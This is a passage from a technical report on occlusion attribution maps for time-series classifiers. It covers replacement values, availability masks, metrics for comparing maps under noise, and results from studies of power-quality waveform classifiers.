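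Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, replaced 20 or 50 per cent of the values in each test series with zeros, random noise or the output of a generator, and repeated this 50 times. The classifiers were generally most accurate with generated values. He concludes that these are closer to the training distribution, which is plausible. But he had trained the generator to reconstruct hidden values, so its output may also have restored information that zeros and noise destroyed, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations.

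An experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They trained their activity-recognition network with and without simulated sensor failures, then tested both versions with 30 per cent of the input missing. The table gives the drop in macro-F1 compared with complete data.

| What is missing | Trained without failures | Trained with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated samples | 3.0 | 0.3 |
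| Blocks of time | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Measurement axes | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Kinds of sensor | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Whole body-worn units | 6.0 | 3.4 |

When isolated samples are missing, training removes almost all of the loss. The remaining samples evidently contained enough information, and the first network failed mostly because it had not learned to handle gaps. In an occlusion map of that network, this failure would have appeared as importance. When whole units are missing, more than half of the loss remains, so at least some of it probably reflects information that the other sensors cannot supply.

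This supports the usual reply to the objection, that a model trained on gaps responds sensibly to them. The reply applies only to gaps that resemble those in training. In Meng's experiment, zeros beat generated values on one dataset, InsectWingbeat. He suggests that this is because 57 per cent of its values were missing and he had filled them with zeros before training. But he had done the same with three other datasets in which 30 to 57 per cent of values were missing, and generated values still did better on those. The InsectWingbeat classifier was also right only 29 per cent of the time, so its result is weak evidence that training on zeros is enough to make them a good replacement.

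Retraining can also change the evidence a network uses. The map of a network that has learned to work without a sensor does not explain the original network. The retrained network may also learn from the gaps themselves. If electrodes come loose more often during exercise, it can learn to treat a flat line as a sign of exercise.

### A hidden segment as a failed sensor

Some sensors output zeros when they fail. For these sensors, occluding a segment with zeros shows how the model would respond if the sensor failed during that segment. An engineer can use this result to decide which electrode needs a backup, but a cardiologist who wants to know which part of the ECG led to the diagnosis needs a different measure.

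The two can differ widely. Suppose the classifier has an extra class for unreadable recordings and chooses it whenever it detects a flat line. Replacing any two seconds with a flat line then lowers the predicted probability of a premature beat, even if those seconds contain nothing of interest. The map correctly shows that a dropout anywhere would spoil the diagnosis, but it gives little information about how the broad beat affects the classification.

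After standardisation, a zero in the data could be either an average reading or a missing one, so Fan and colleagues' network relies on the availability mask *M*, which marks missing readings with a zero. The mask helped when one kind of sensor was missing, but hardly at all when a whole body-worn unit was missing (macro-F1 was 90.3 with the mask-aware parts and 90.2 without). Fan and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise a whole unit reading zero without a mask because the pattern is distinctive.

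For such a model, occlusion has to change the mask to match the question:

- **To simulate a dropout,** write zeros into the segment and set the mask to zero there as well.
- **To ask what the readings contributed,** write in plausible readings and leave the mask at one.

Replacing the hidden segment with zeros without changing the mask represents a working sensor that measured an average value. This is a legitimate comparison, but it does not simulate a sensor failure. Marking a value as missing but leaving it nonzero produces an input that never occurs in training, because Fan and colleagues multiply every reading by its mask.

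Changing the mask can affect more than the hidden readings. Fan and colleagues' network gives less weight to time steps at which many channels are missing. Hiding one of 113 channels barely changes that weight, but hiding all of them makes the network largely disregard those time steps, so the importance score includes the effect of this reweighting. Where a reading was already missing, simulating a dropout changes nothing, so the score is exactly zero.

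### Replacements that favour one class

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that the same replacement can strongly affect recordings of one class and have almost no effect on those of another. They used replacements to test finished attribution maps, but occlusion works the same way, by overwriting samples and tracking the probability of the predicted class.

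They trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public datasets. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings and Wafer contains measurements from chip production, each with two classes. ElectricDevices has seven classes of household appliance. For up to 300 test series per class, they computed attribution maps with occlusion and four gradient methods. They then overwrote up to half of each series in steps of 2 per cent, once starting with the highest-scored samples and once with the lowest-scored. Each order produces a curve of the model's predicted probability, and the degradation score is the average gap between the two curves. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a good map should score well above zero.

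The replacements were zero, the mean of the preceding tenth of the series, two kinds of random number, the reading with its sign reversed and the reading subtracted from the series maximum. Baer and colleagues also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. To penalise uneven results, they subtracted half the difference between the two classes from the average. With equal numbers in each class, this gives exactly the score of the weaker class, from which the stronger one follows. For occlusion maps of InceptionTime, with zero as the replacement, the scores were:

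| Dataset | Average | Weaker class | Stronger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

For one of the two FordA classes, overwriting the most important samples had no more effect than overwriting the least important, so the average of 0.205 describes neither class. ElectricDevices was less uneven, scoring 0.269 before the adjustment and 0.162 after it, although averaging over 21 pairs of classes can hide a large difference between two of them.

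The value of the constant mattered too. On Wafer, the weaker class scored 0.056 when the replacement was 1 and −0.337 when it was −1. The negative score means that overwriting the supposedly unimportant samples did more damage than overwriting the supposedly important ones. The maps would look worse than useless if judged by the second score alone, although only the replacement had changed.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain values with certain classes. They did not test this directly, but the linear model shows how it could work. In that model, the importance scores add up to the difference between the recording's score and the score of a signal made only of replacement values. If a heart classifier classifies a flat line as normal, overwriting a normal ECG with zeros leaves the diagnosis unchanged and the map is almost blank, while an abnormal ECG gets a map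 with strong highlights. Running the model once on a signal made only of replacement values would reveal this bias before anyone reads the maps.

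## Measuring how much an explanation has changed

An occlusion map depends on the window, the replacement value and the target class. To find out what noise or a gap does to the map, experimenters have to keep all of these fixed and change only the recording. The paired test works like this:

1. Compute the attribution map *R* of a clean recording *X*.
2. Add a known corruption to get *X̃*.
3. Compute the map *R̃* of *X̃* with the same network, target class, window, stride and replacement value.
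4. If the corruption shifted the signal in time, shift *R̃* back by the same number of samples and drop the samples at the ends that have no partner.
5. Compare *R* with *R̃*, then repeat with fresh noise or a new gap, and on other recordings.

Fixing the target class matters most when the diagnosis changes. If noise changes the diagnosis from "premature beat" to "normal" and the second map explains "normal", the two maps explain different outputs. The replacement value can also change unnoticed. If it is the recording's mean, a gap recorded as zeros pulls it towards zero, so recomputing the mean from *X̃* gives a different replacement value.

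Without the alignment in step 4, a good map can look unstable. Suppose a map highlights a block of 20 samples and the signal arrives five samples late. The block should move too, but the old and new blocks then share only 15 of the 25 samples they cover together, an overlap of 0.60. This movement may also explain why *CoLaX* has lower overlap under time shifts, as its developers suggest.

### One pair of maps, several measures

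Suppose a recording has six segments, and the broad beat covers segments 1 and 2. Corruption changes the map as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Segment | Clean score | Corrupted score | Clean rank | Corrupted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 6 | 5 |

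Each of the usual measures ignores something:

| Measure | Result | If the maps were identical | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.52 | 1 | overall strength of the map |
| Spearman correlation | 0.43 | 1 | size of the scores |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 1 | everything below the top two |
| Wasserstein distance between score values | 0.067 | 0 | position |
| Wasserstein distance along time | 1.04 segments | 0 | overall strength of the map |
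| Change in localisation | −0.67 | 0 | movement outside the event |

The Pearson correlation between two maps is Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ*a*ᵢ² Σ*b*ᵢ²), where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the maps' scores after subtracting each map's mean. Here it is 0.0613/√(0.1885 × 0.0735) = 0.52. Doubling every score in one map leaves the correlation unchanged, so it does not reflect the overall shrinking of scores that saturated probabilities cause.

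The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a segment's two ranks and *n* is the number of segments. The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0.43. Segment 3 contributes 9 of the 20 because it falls from third to last, although its score changed by only 0.06. Segment 1 contributes only 4, although its score fell by 0.30. In a long recording where most samples score near zero, the Spearman correlation mainly reflects the order of those samples, even though they hardly matter.

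Top-*L* overlap compares only the *L* highest-scoring segments of each map. The top two are segments 1 and 2 in the clean map and segments 2 and 4 in the corrupted one, so the maps share one of three distinct segments, an overlap of 0.33. In short maps, the overlap depends heavily on *L*. Here it is 0 for the top one and 0.50 for the top three. Researchers should therefore choose *L* before they see the results. The overlap can also be well below the correlation for the same maps. Under noise, the top positions in the maps of *CoLaX* overlapped by 0.88 on average, despite the near-perfect rank correlation.

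The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For the score values, it is calculated by sorting both lists and averaging the absolute differences, which gives 0.40/6 = 0.067. This shows whether a map has become flatter or sharper, but it does not depend on where the scores are. The distance between the clean map and its reverse is zero, even though the highlight moves from the start of the recording to the end.

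A more useful version treats each map as one unit of importance spread over time. It adds up the absolute differences between the maps' running totals, which gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.31 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 1.04. This means the importance has to move by about one segment on average to turn one map into the other. Occlusion scores can be negative and need not sum to 1, so this version requires taking their absolute values and rescaling them to sum to 1 first.

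Change in localisation measures the difference in how well the clean and corrupted maps match the known event. The top two in the clean map match the broad beat exactly, but in the corrupted map the overlap falls from 1 to 0.33, a change of −0.67. The share of importance inside the event falls less sharply, from 0.80 to 0.55. If both maps miss the event, the change is zero even when they highlight different places.

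For models that label every time step, *Don't Get Me Wrong* proposes a localisation score with two equally important roles to check: whether the map highlights any of the event, and how much of the event it highlights. With equal weights, a map that highlights four of ten event samples scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The coverage part can favour the front, middle or back of the event, and favouring the front is useful when early detection matters. But a map that highlights the whole recording can also score well, so the samples outside the event need a separate score.

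### When the highlight moves a little

Correlation falls by the same amount whether importance moves a short or a long way in time. If one segment out of six holds all the importance, moving that importance to any other segment gives a Pearson correlation of −0.2. The Wasserstein distance along time increases with the length of the move, from 1 for one segment to 3 for three.

Dynamic time warping is more tolerant of shifts in time. It lets a sample in one map match several neighbouring samples in the other, as long as the order stays the same, and adds up the remaining differences. A single highlight can then move by one segment without increasing the total, but it can also move across most of the recording, so the method needs a limit on how far apart matching samples may be.

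*Don't Get Me Wrong* uses this distance to compare the maps of different recordings from the same class. It could also help in a paired test when a wireless recorder has lost an unknown number of samples, so the signals can't be aligned exactly. Plain noise doesn't move the heartbeat, so warping would only hide real changes. In the same paper, Guided GradCAM, a gradient method, gave highly stable maps on this measure, probably because of their low resolution. Long occlusion windows also produce coarse maps, which may look stable for the same reason.

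### The largest change near an input

Averaging over many noisy copies can hide a rare but drastic change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as

max ‖*R̃* − *R*‖ over all *X̃* with ‖*X̃* − *X*‖ ≤ *r*

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, and *r* is the radius of a small ball around the input. For the six-segment maps, ‖*R̃* − *R*‖ is 0.37. Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by drawing random inputs from the ball and keeping the largest change. This estimate cannot exceed the true maximum and tends to grow with the number of draws, so a fair comparison uses the same number of draws for every method.

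*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends considering the maximum as well as the average, because one large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings. Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, though. With a window of 60 and a stride of 1, explaining fifty noisy copies of a 640-sample waveform takes 29,100 model runs. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, the calculation for one network and dataset reached its time limit of 12 days.

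For a standardised recording of 640 samples, a small ball of radius 1 corresponds to white noise at about 28 dB. Noise at 20 dB moves the recording by about 2.5, and setting 60 samples to zero moves it by about 7.7. A test with radius 1 therefore covers light noise but not these larger changes.

Raw distances also depend on the scale of the scores. In *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022) explained a network that recognises emotional states from wearable sensors. They perturbed either the earlier or the later half of each window, kept only copies with the same predicted class, and also compared the maps of similar training windows. The choice of half usually made little difference. The maximum sensitivity of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was about 12.5 on one dataset and 3 on the other, while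 the two other methods stayed below 1. Fouladgar and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did badly because its scores are larger, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about stability.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses the percentage change of each score instead. On tables of credit, bail and income data, SmoothGrad was on average the most stable of the methods tested. The data and networks differed too, so the scaling may not be the reason for the reversal. Percentage changes are also a problem in occlusion maps, where many scores are near zero. In the six-segment example, segment 6 rises from 0.00 to 0.06, which is an infinite percentage change. Dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the clean map avoids this and gives 0.37/0.60, or about 63 per cent.

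### How much overlap is chance

Two unrelated maps still share some of their top positions. Suppose each map selects *L* of *T* positions at random, a fraction *q* = *L*/*T*. Each position in the first selection has a probability *q* of being in the second, so the selections share *qL* positions on average. Together they cover 2*L* − *qL* positions. Dividing the first number by the second gives a chance overlap of about

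*q*/(2 − *q*)

This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. For two positions out of six, the formula gives 0.20 and the exact value is 0.24, so the overlap of 0.33 in the example is barely better than chance. *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) also calculates the expected overlap of random selections to judge how stable an algorithm's choices are when the data change.

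| Fraction selected | Chance overlap | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.80 |

When each map selects more than half of the positions, the selections must share at least 2*L* − *T* positions. Together they cover at most *T*, so the overlap cannot fall below 2*q* − 1. If researchers set *L* to the length of an event that fills 90 per cent of the signal, even the worst possible method scores 0.80. The same limit applies to localisation, which is why so little could be learned about the maps from the long disturbances in the power-quality study.

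Kuncheva's index corrects for chance. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes it and the uncorrected overlap as the most widely accepted measures for lists of top features. If the two selections share *s* positions, the index is

(*sT* − *L*²) / (*L*(*T* − *L*))

The score equals 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones. It is 0.25 in the six-segment example. In the 90 per cent case, the lowest possible overlap of 0.80 corresponds to a score of −0.11.

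Both formulas assume that a random map scatters its top positions, but occlusion highlights continuous stretches. Two random blocks that each cover a tenth of a long signal overlap by about 0.08 on average, rather than the 0.05 expected for scattered positions. Comparing the clean map of one recording with the corrupted map of another gives a more realistic baseline. It also accounts for datasets in which even unrelated maps tend to agree because every heartbeat sits in the middle of its window.

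### Why the map changed

Even a large, well-measured change can have three different causes:

- **Different evidence:** the network now relies on other parts of the signal.
- **Lost evidence:** the corruption destroyed what the network used before.
- **Unstable estimate:** the map depends heavily on random draws or arbitrary settings.

The explanation method is at fault only when its estimate is unstable. In the other two cases, a faithful map has to change. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robust Explainability* that a model's errors are hard to separate from those of the attribution method. A paired test makes them easier to separate because the experimenter has the clean recording and knows exactly how it was damaged.

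An unstable estimate is the easiest to detect, because the map varies even when the recording stays the same. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) fixes one time series, changes only the set of reference signals ten times and measures how similar the maps are. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run each method 50 times on the same input and check how far down the ranking the features remain distinguishable. They measure how much the distributions of two features' scores overlap, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for fully separate ones. If each segment's repeated scores in the clean map were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the distance would be 0.81 between segments 1 and 2 but only 0.15 between segments 4 and 5, so a swap between segments 4 and 5 would mean little.

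Occlusion with a fixed replacement would always pass this test because it gives the same map every time. The experimenter has to vary the settings instead, for example by starting the windows half a stride later or filling them by interpolation rather than with zeros. If maps of the same clean recording correlate at only 0.6 across such choices, a correlation of 0.6 between the clean and corrupted maps is no evidence that noise changed the map. The corrupted recording needs the same check, because the estimate may be unstable only for that recording.

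To test for lost evidence, the clean values of one segment can be copied back into the corrupted recording. If the output and the map recover, the damage to that segment caused the change. The damaged segment may still contain the information, but in a form the network cannot use because of the noise. Training a new network on corrupted recordings helps to check this. If the new network classifies them well, enough information survived, as it did when Fan and colleagues removed isolated samples. If it fails, the information is probably gone, although a better network might still find it.

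Checking whether the network relies on different evidence after corruption requires a test on the corrupted recording. In the six-segment example, segment 4 now ranks above segment 1. Hiding both again with the same replacement would only reproduce the map, so the experimenter should use several other replacements. If hiding segment 4 still lowers the output more than hiding segment 1, the network probably relies more on segment 4.

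Splitting the pairs by whether the predicted class changed also helps. If the class changed, Nielsen and colleagues expect the map to change too. A large change in the map is more suspicious when the class stayed the same, but the network may have reached that class in a different way. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a small network in which slightly perturbed points keep their class, although their internal representations resemble those of the other class. They therefore divide the change in the map by the change in either the internal representation or the raw output scores. A high ratio means that the map changed much more than the representation or the scores did. The two ratios can disagree, so both are worth computing.

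*CoLaX*, Fouladgar and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues all discard pairs whose predicted class changed. Heavier noise changes more predictions, so the remaining pairs are increasingly easy ones, and the maps can look more stable than they are. Papers that filter this way should report how many pairs they dropped at each noise level.

The effect of noise on a map can be compared with the effect of retraining the network. If noise lowers the correlation between one network's clean and corrupted maps to 0.8, it has changed the map less than retraining did on average for most methods in the ECG study by Arends and colleagues. Comparing several retrained networks can also help to locate the cause of a change. If the same gap in the signal moves the highlight to the same segment in all of them, the cause is probably in the signal, but if the highlight moves in only one, the cause is more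 likely that network or its attribution estimate.

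## What additive noise does to an occlusion map

Occlusion compares the model's output on the full recording with its output on an occluded copy. Both inputs contain the same noise, except that the copy lacks the noise that was under the window. How much the noise affects the map depends on the model, and the linear model is the simplest case to start with.

### Noise inside one window

Suppose the model score is a constant plus the sum of *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, where *x*ₖ is the reading at sample *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. Each reading now contains an error *e*ₖ. If the replacement value stays fixed, the errors outside the window appear in both runs and cancel, so the score of window *i* becomes

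*R̃*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σ*w*ₖ*e*ₖ

with the sum running over the samples inside the window. For white noise with standard deviation *σ*, the extra term averages zero over many recordings and has variance

*σ*²Σ*w*ₖ² = *σ*²‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights in the window. The error is therefore greatest where the model is most sensitive, whatever the signal is doing there. A heavily weighted stretch whose readings happen to equal the replacement value scores zero on the clean recording, yet on a noisy one it gets some of the largest errors.

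Longer windows help against white noise because positive and negative errors partly cancel. With *m* samples of equal weight, the standard deviation of the error grows with √*m*, while the score grows with *m*. Drift does not cancel in this way. If it is constant across the window, every sample has the same error, so the standard deviation grows with *m*, as fast as the score. The table assumes weights of 1, readings 1 above the replacement value and *σ* = 0.5.

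| Samples in the window | Clean score | Typical error, white noise | Typical error, drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 64 | 64 | 4 | 32 |

For drift to do no more harm than white noise, its power has to be *m* times smaller. With a window of *m* = 60 samples, the difference is 18 dB. A test with white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB therefore corresponds to drift at 38 dB, but drift in a real ECG can be larger than the heartbeat.

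The difference also affects rankings. In the earlier linear example, replacing segments A and B with the channel mean gave them importance scores of 3 and 2. If each segment has 25 samples and *σ* is 1, white noise reverses their order in about 1 per cent of recordings, while a separate constant drift of the same size in each segment reverses it in about 33 per cent.

Some correlated noise is less harmful. If the weights in a window add up to zero, as they do in a filter that responds to slopes or spikes, a constant offset has no effect. Oscillating noise can also cancel out. Chen and colleagues added harmonics (extra waves at five and seven times the mains frequency) to voltage waveforms that already had noise at 30 dB. The harmonics had about three times the power of the noise, but they lowered accuracy only from 50.3 to 46.0 per cent and hardly changed how well the maps located the disturbance.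 Both waves complete whole periods within the one-cycle window, so with equal weights their errors would add up to zero. However, a real network's weights are not equal, and this one was already failing on about half of the waveforms before the harmonics were added.

A replacement value computed from the noisy recording has its own errors. With linear interpolation and equal weights of 1, errors in the two samples next to the window add *m*²*σ*²/2 to the variance, and the readings inside the window add *mσ*². For a window of 60 samples, these terms are 1,800*σ*² and 60*σ*², so the typical error is 5.6 times as large as with a fixed value. Averaging several samples on each side before interpolating would reduce this error.

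### The part that all windows share

For any model, linear or not, the change in a window's score is the difference between two changes in the output:

*R̃*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ = [*f*(*X̃*) − *f*(*X*)] − [*f*(*X̃*⁽ⁱ⁾) − *f*(*X*⁽ⁱ⁾)]

The first bracket is the effect of the noise on the full recording. It doesn't depend on the window, so it shifts every score by the same amount. The second bracket is the effect of the noise on the occluded copy, and it varies from window to window.

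Adding the same number to every score changes neither their order nor their correlation with the clean scores. This still holds after averaging over overlapping windows, because every average shifts by that same number. A classifier can therefore lose much of its confidence while the signed map keeps its shape.

Taking absolute values removes this protection. In the four-segment ECG, the classifier gave a premature beat a probability of 0.90, and hiding the broad beat in segment 2 lowered it by 0.50. Suppose noise lowers the probability for the full recording to 0.50 but doesn't change the probabilities for the occluded copies. This is artificial, but it isolates the part of the noise's effect that all the segment scores share.

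| Hidden segment | Clean score | Noisy score | Clean absolute value | Noisy absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.44 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The signed scores have a correlation of exactly 1, and segment 2 still ranks first. With absolute values, the correlation is −0.97 and segment 2 drops from first to last. Subtracting the median score from each map before taking absolute values avoids the worst of this distortion, but it also changes what a score of zero means.

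### How far the correlation falls

What lowers the correlation of signed maps is the part that differs between windows. Let *V* be the variance of the clean scores across the windows of one recording, and *N* the variance of this differing part. If the two are unrelated, the covariance between the clean and noisy scores is *V*, and the noisy scores have variance *V* + *N*. The correlation is then approximately

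*V* / √(*V*(*V* + *N*)) = √(*V*/(*V* + *N*))

With *V* = 0.04 and *N* = 0.016, the correlation is √(0.04/0.056), or 0.85. In the linear model, *N* is proportional to the noise power, so 10 dB more noise makes *N* ten times as large. At *N* = 0.16, the correlation falls to √(0.04/0.20), or 0.45.

| *N* relative to *V* | Correlation with the clean map |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
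| 100 | 0.10 |

The correlation falls slowly at first and then steeply. Once *N* is much larger than *V*, every further 10 dB of noise divides the correlation by about 3.2, the square root of ten. A nearly flat clean map has a small *V*, so even weak noise obscures its pattern. This need not matter to a user, since a flat map gives little information about where the evidence lies.

A clean recording is rarely available for comparison, but two noisy copies of the same signal can be used to estimate how well their maps correlate with the clean map. If the noise in the two copies is independent and equally strong, their maps should correlate with each other at *V*/(*V* + *N*), which is the square of each map's correlation with the clean map. If the two noisy maps correlate at 0.5, each should correlate with the clean map at about 0.71. Two ECG electrodes placed close together might approximate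 these conditions, although movement would disturb both at once.

The formula assumes that noise adds to the clean pattern and leaves it intact, but a saturated or failing classifier can shrink all the scores. The formula also describes an average, so a single waveform is a poor test of it. The 581 windows of 60 samples in a 640-sample waveform overlap so heavily that they contain about as much independent information as ten separate windows, and the correlation between two unrelated maps of this kind can easily reach 0.3 by chance.

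*CoLaX* reports a rank correlation of 0.99, which would mean that *N* was only about 2 per cent of *V*. That figure averages five noise levels, four of them mild. If the loss of correlation grew with the noise power, the strongest level alone, at roughly 20 dB, would give about 0.96. However, the method is not occlusion, and it keeps only cases where the prediction is unchanged, which removes those where the shared part of the change is likely to be largest.

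### A paired test on voltage waveforms

The most detailed test of occlusion itself comes from the group that studied deployed power-quality classifiers, in their work on the smaller network, which used windows of 60 samples. They generated voltage waveforms with 15 types of disturbance and trained five small convolutional networks on them, identical except for their random seeds. They then computed each network's occlusion map for the correct class, took the absolute values and averaged the five maps.

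They then distorted the waveforms in six ways: white noise at 30 and 20 dB, amplitude changes of 5 per cent up and down, and two circular shifts, in which samples pushed off one end return at the other. After each shift, they moved the map back before comparing it with the original. The test covered 7,214 of the study's 7,500 waveforms. Including the other 286 would have changed the overall average correlation at 20 dB by less than 0.05, even if their correlations had all been 1 or all been −1.

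Because eight of the 15 disturbances fill almost the whole waveform, the group also report results for the other seven: sags, swells, interruptions, notches, spikes, and impulsive and oscillatory transients. On these, the average correlation between the original and distorted maps was:

| Distortion | Correlation, seven classes |
|---|---|
| White noise, 30 dB | 0.287 |
| White noise, 20 dB | 0.112 |
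| Amplitude changed by 5% | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Shifted in time, then aligned | about 0.82 |

Over all 15 classes, the correlation was about 0.4 at 30 dB and 0.138 at 20 dB. At 30 dB, the noise has only 3 per cent of the signal's amplitude and barely shows on a plotted curve, but it made most of these maps unrecognisable.

Noise changed the maps far more than amplitude scaling did, and the size of the distortion does not explain the difference. Scaling every reading by 5 per cent produces an error with the same power as noise at 26 dB, which lies between the two noise levels tested. Even so, the correlations of 0.66 to 0.70 under scaling are low. In a linear model with zero as the replacement value, scaling the signal scales every score equally and the correlation stays at 1. Some departure from this is expected in the networks, because sags and swells are defined by their amplitude, but the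 low correlations show how far the networks are from linear.

Amplitude changes also show that a map can change without getting worse. On the seven classes, the top positions before and after the amplitude change overlapped by only 0.49 to 0.51, but their overlap with the true disturbance stayed the same on average. Noise lowered the overlap with the true disturbance from about 0.30, by 0.095 at 30 dB and 0.104 at 20 dB. The tenfold increase in noise power from 30 dB to 20 dB therefore barely reduced localisation further, although it made the correlation much worse. Much of the remaining overlap may be chance, since a sag that lasts for half of the waveform overlaps a random selection by 0.33.

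The study also uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the five networks' scores at each sample before and after the distortion. The average distance was 0.562 at 20 dB but at most 0.007 after aligned shifts. Drops in probability cannot exceed 1, so 0.562 is very large. It would be consistent with a collapse in the probability of the correct class, which changes every window's score at once. Because the group discarded the signs, such a collapse could also have rearranged the maps.

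### When the classifier fails as well

The larger network in the study of deployed classifiers shows how likely such a collapse is. Chen and colleagues trained it on noise-free waveforms and tested it on 7,500 waveforms at three levels of white noise. They then compared the combined maps from 100 versions of its weights with the true disturbance.

| Noise | Accuracy | Share of importance inside the disturbance | Overlap with the disturbance |
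|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.3% | 0.665 | 0.708 |
| 30 dB | 50.3% | 0.603 | 0.611 |
| 20 dB | 30.0% | 0.602 | 0.610 |
| 10 dB | 12.4% | 0.600 | 0.584 |

Chen and colleagues correctly note that localisation declines more slowly than accuracy, but the eight long disturbances raise the scores in both localisation columns. If the long disturbances keep an overlap near 1, the overlap for the others roughly halves between clean waveforms and noise at 30 dB, from about 0.4 to under 0.2.

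At 10 dB, the share of importance inside the disturbance was 0.91 for waveforms that the network still classified correctly and 0.55 for the rest. The 0.91 is probably high because the few correctly classified waveforms mostly had long disturbances. It is far above the average of 0.665 for clean waveforms, and noise can hardly have improved the maps. The gap is therefore not evidence that maps are trustworthy whenever the classifier is right. Comparing correct and incorrect cases within each disturbance type would settle this.

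The smaller networks may have coped better with the added noise because their waveforms already contained some. If they failed in a similar way, however, the correlations of 0.287 and 0.112 reflect the classifier's failure to detect the disturbance as much as the explanation method's failure to locate it. A test could distinguish these causes by also reporting, for each class, the correlation for waveforms with stable predictions.

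Disagreement between maps from different versions of the weights gives a user some warning. The band covering most of the maps widened from an average of 0.117 on clean waveforms to 0.155 at 10 dB. But from 30 dB to 20 dB it narrowed slightly, from 0.138 to 0.134, while accuracy fell by 20 points, so its width is a poor gauge of how bad the noise is.

### Does the formula fit?

The correlation formula can predict the correlations at 20 dB from those at 30 dB. For the seven classes, the correlation of 0.287 at 30 dB implies that *N* is 11.1 times *V*. At 20 dB, *N* should be 111 times *V*, which gives a correlation of 0.09; the observed value was 0.112. The same calculation for all 15 classes gives 0.14, and the observed value was 0.138. These predictions were calculated for this report from the study's published averages.

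The match is close, but it may be luck. The formula is for signed scores, but the group used absolute values. It also assumes that *N* grows in proportion to the noise power, which may not hold for a network that responds so strongly to a 5 per cent change in amplitude. The formula applies to one waveform at a time, and very different mixtures of waveforms can give the same average. If 36 per cent of the waveforms had a correlation of 0.8 at 30 dB and the rest had none, the average would also be 0.287, but the prediction for 20 dB would rise from 0.09 to 0.14. The observed 0.112 lies between the two predictions. With only two noise levels, many other rules would fit just as well. Tests at 40 and 50 dB would be more informative, because the formula predicts that the correlation flattens out towards 1 at those levels.

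### Averaging several networks

Averaging the five maps improved localisation on clean waveforms. On the seven classes, the overlap with the disturbance rose from 0.257 for one network to 0.299 for the average. The improvement was very uneven:

| Disturbance | One network | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Swell | 0.618 | 0.773 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.005 | 0.104 |
| Sag | 0.291 | 0.364 |
| Spike | 0.106 | 0.123 |
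| Notch | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Interruption | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.654 | 0.601 |

Swells account for more than half of the total gain. The share of importance inside the disturbance fell from 0.173 to 0.147, so the averaged maps rank the right samples higher but spread their importance more widely. With the larger network, Chen and colleagues found that averaging five networks instead lowered the overlap over all 15 classes, from 0.718 to 0.699. They suggest that separately trained networks rely on different features of the signal, which blurs the combined map.

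The study of the smaller networks also proves a bound on how much the whole set of maps can change. Suppose the average absolute change in each network's map is at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs, where *L* can differ between networks. Then the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of maps, averaged over samples, is at most the average *L* times the distance between the inputs. The proof pairs each network's map of the original input with its map of the distorted input. The same reasoning shows that the averaged map changes no more than the individual maps do on average, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

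In practice, the bound guarantees little because *L* can be very large and may differ for every pair of inputs. Noise at 26 dB and a 5 per cent change in amplitude move a waveform equally far, so distance alone cannot predict which one will disrupt the map. Averaging across the five networks cannot remove the noise entirely either, because they all receive the same errors, and their maps change in the same direction where their weights are similar.

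These results come from simulated waveforms, white noise and one small network design, but the dataset gives the exact location of each disturbance, which heart and machine recordings seldom do.

### Noise from a moving body

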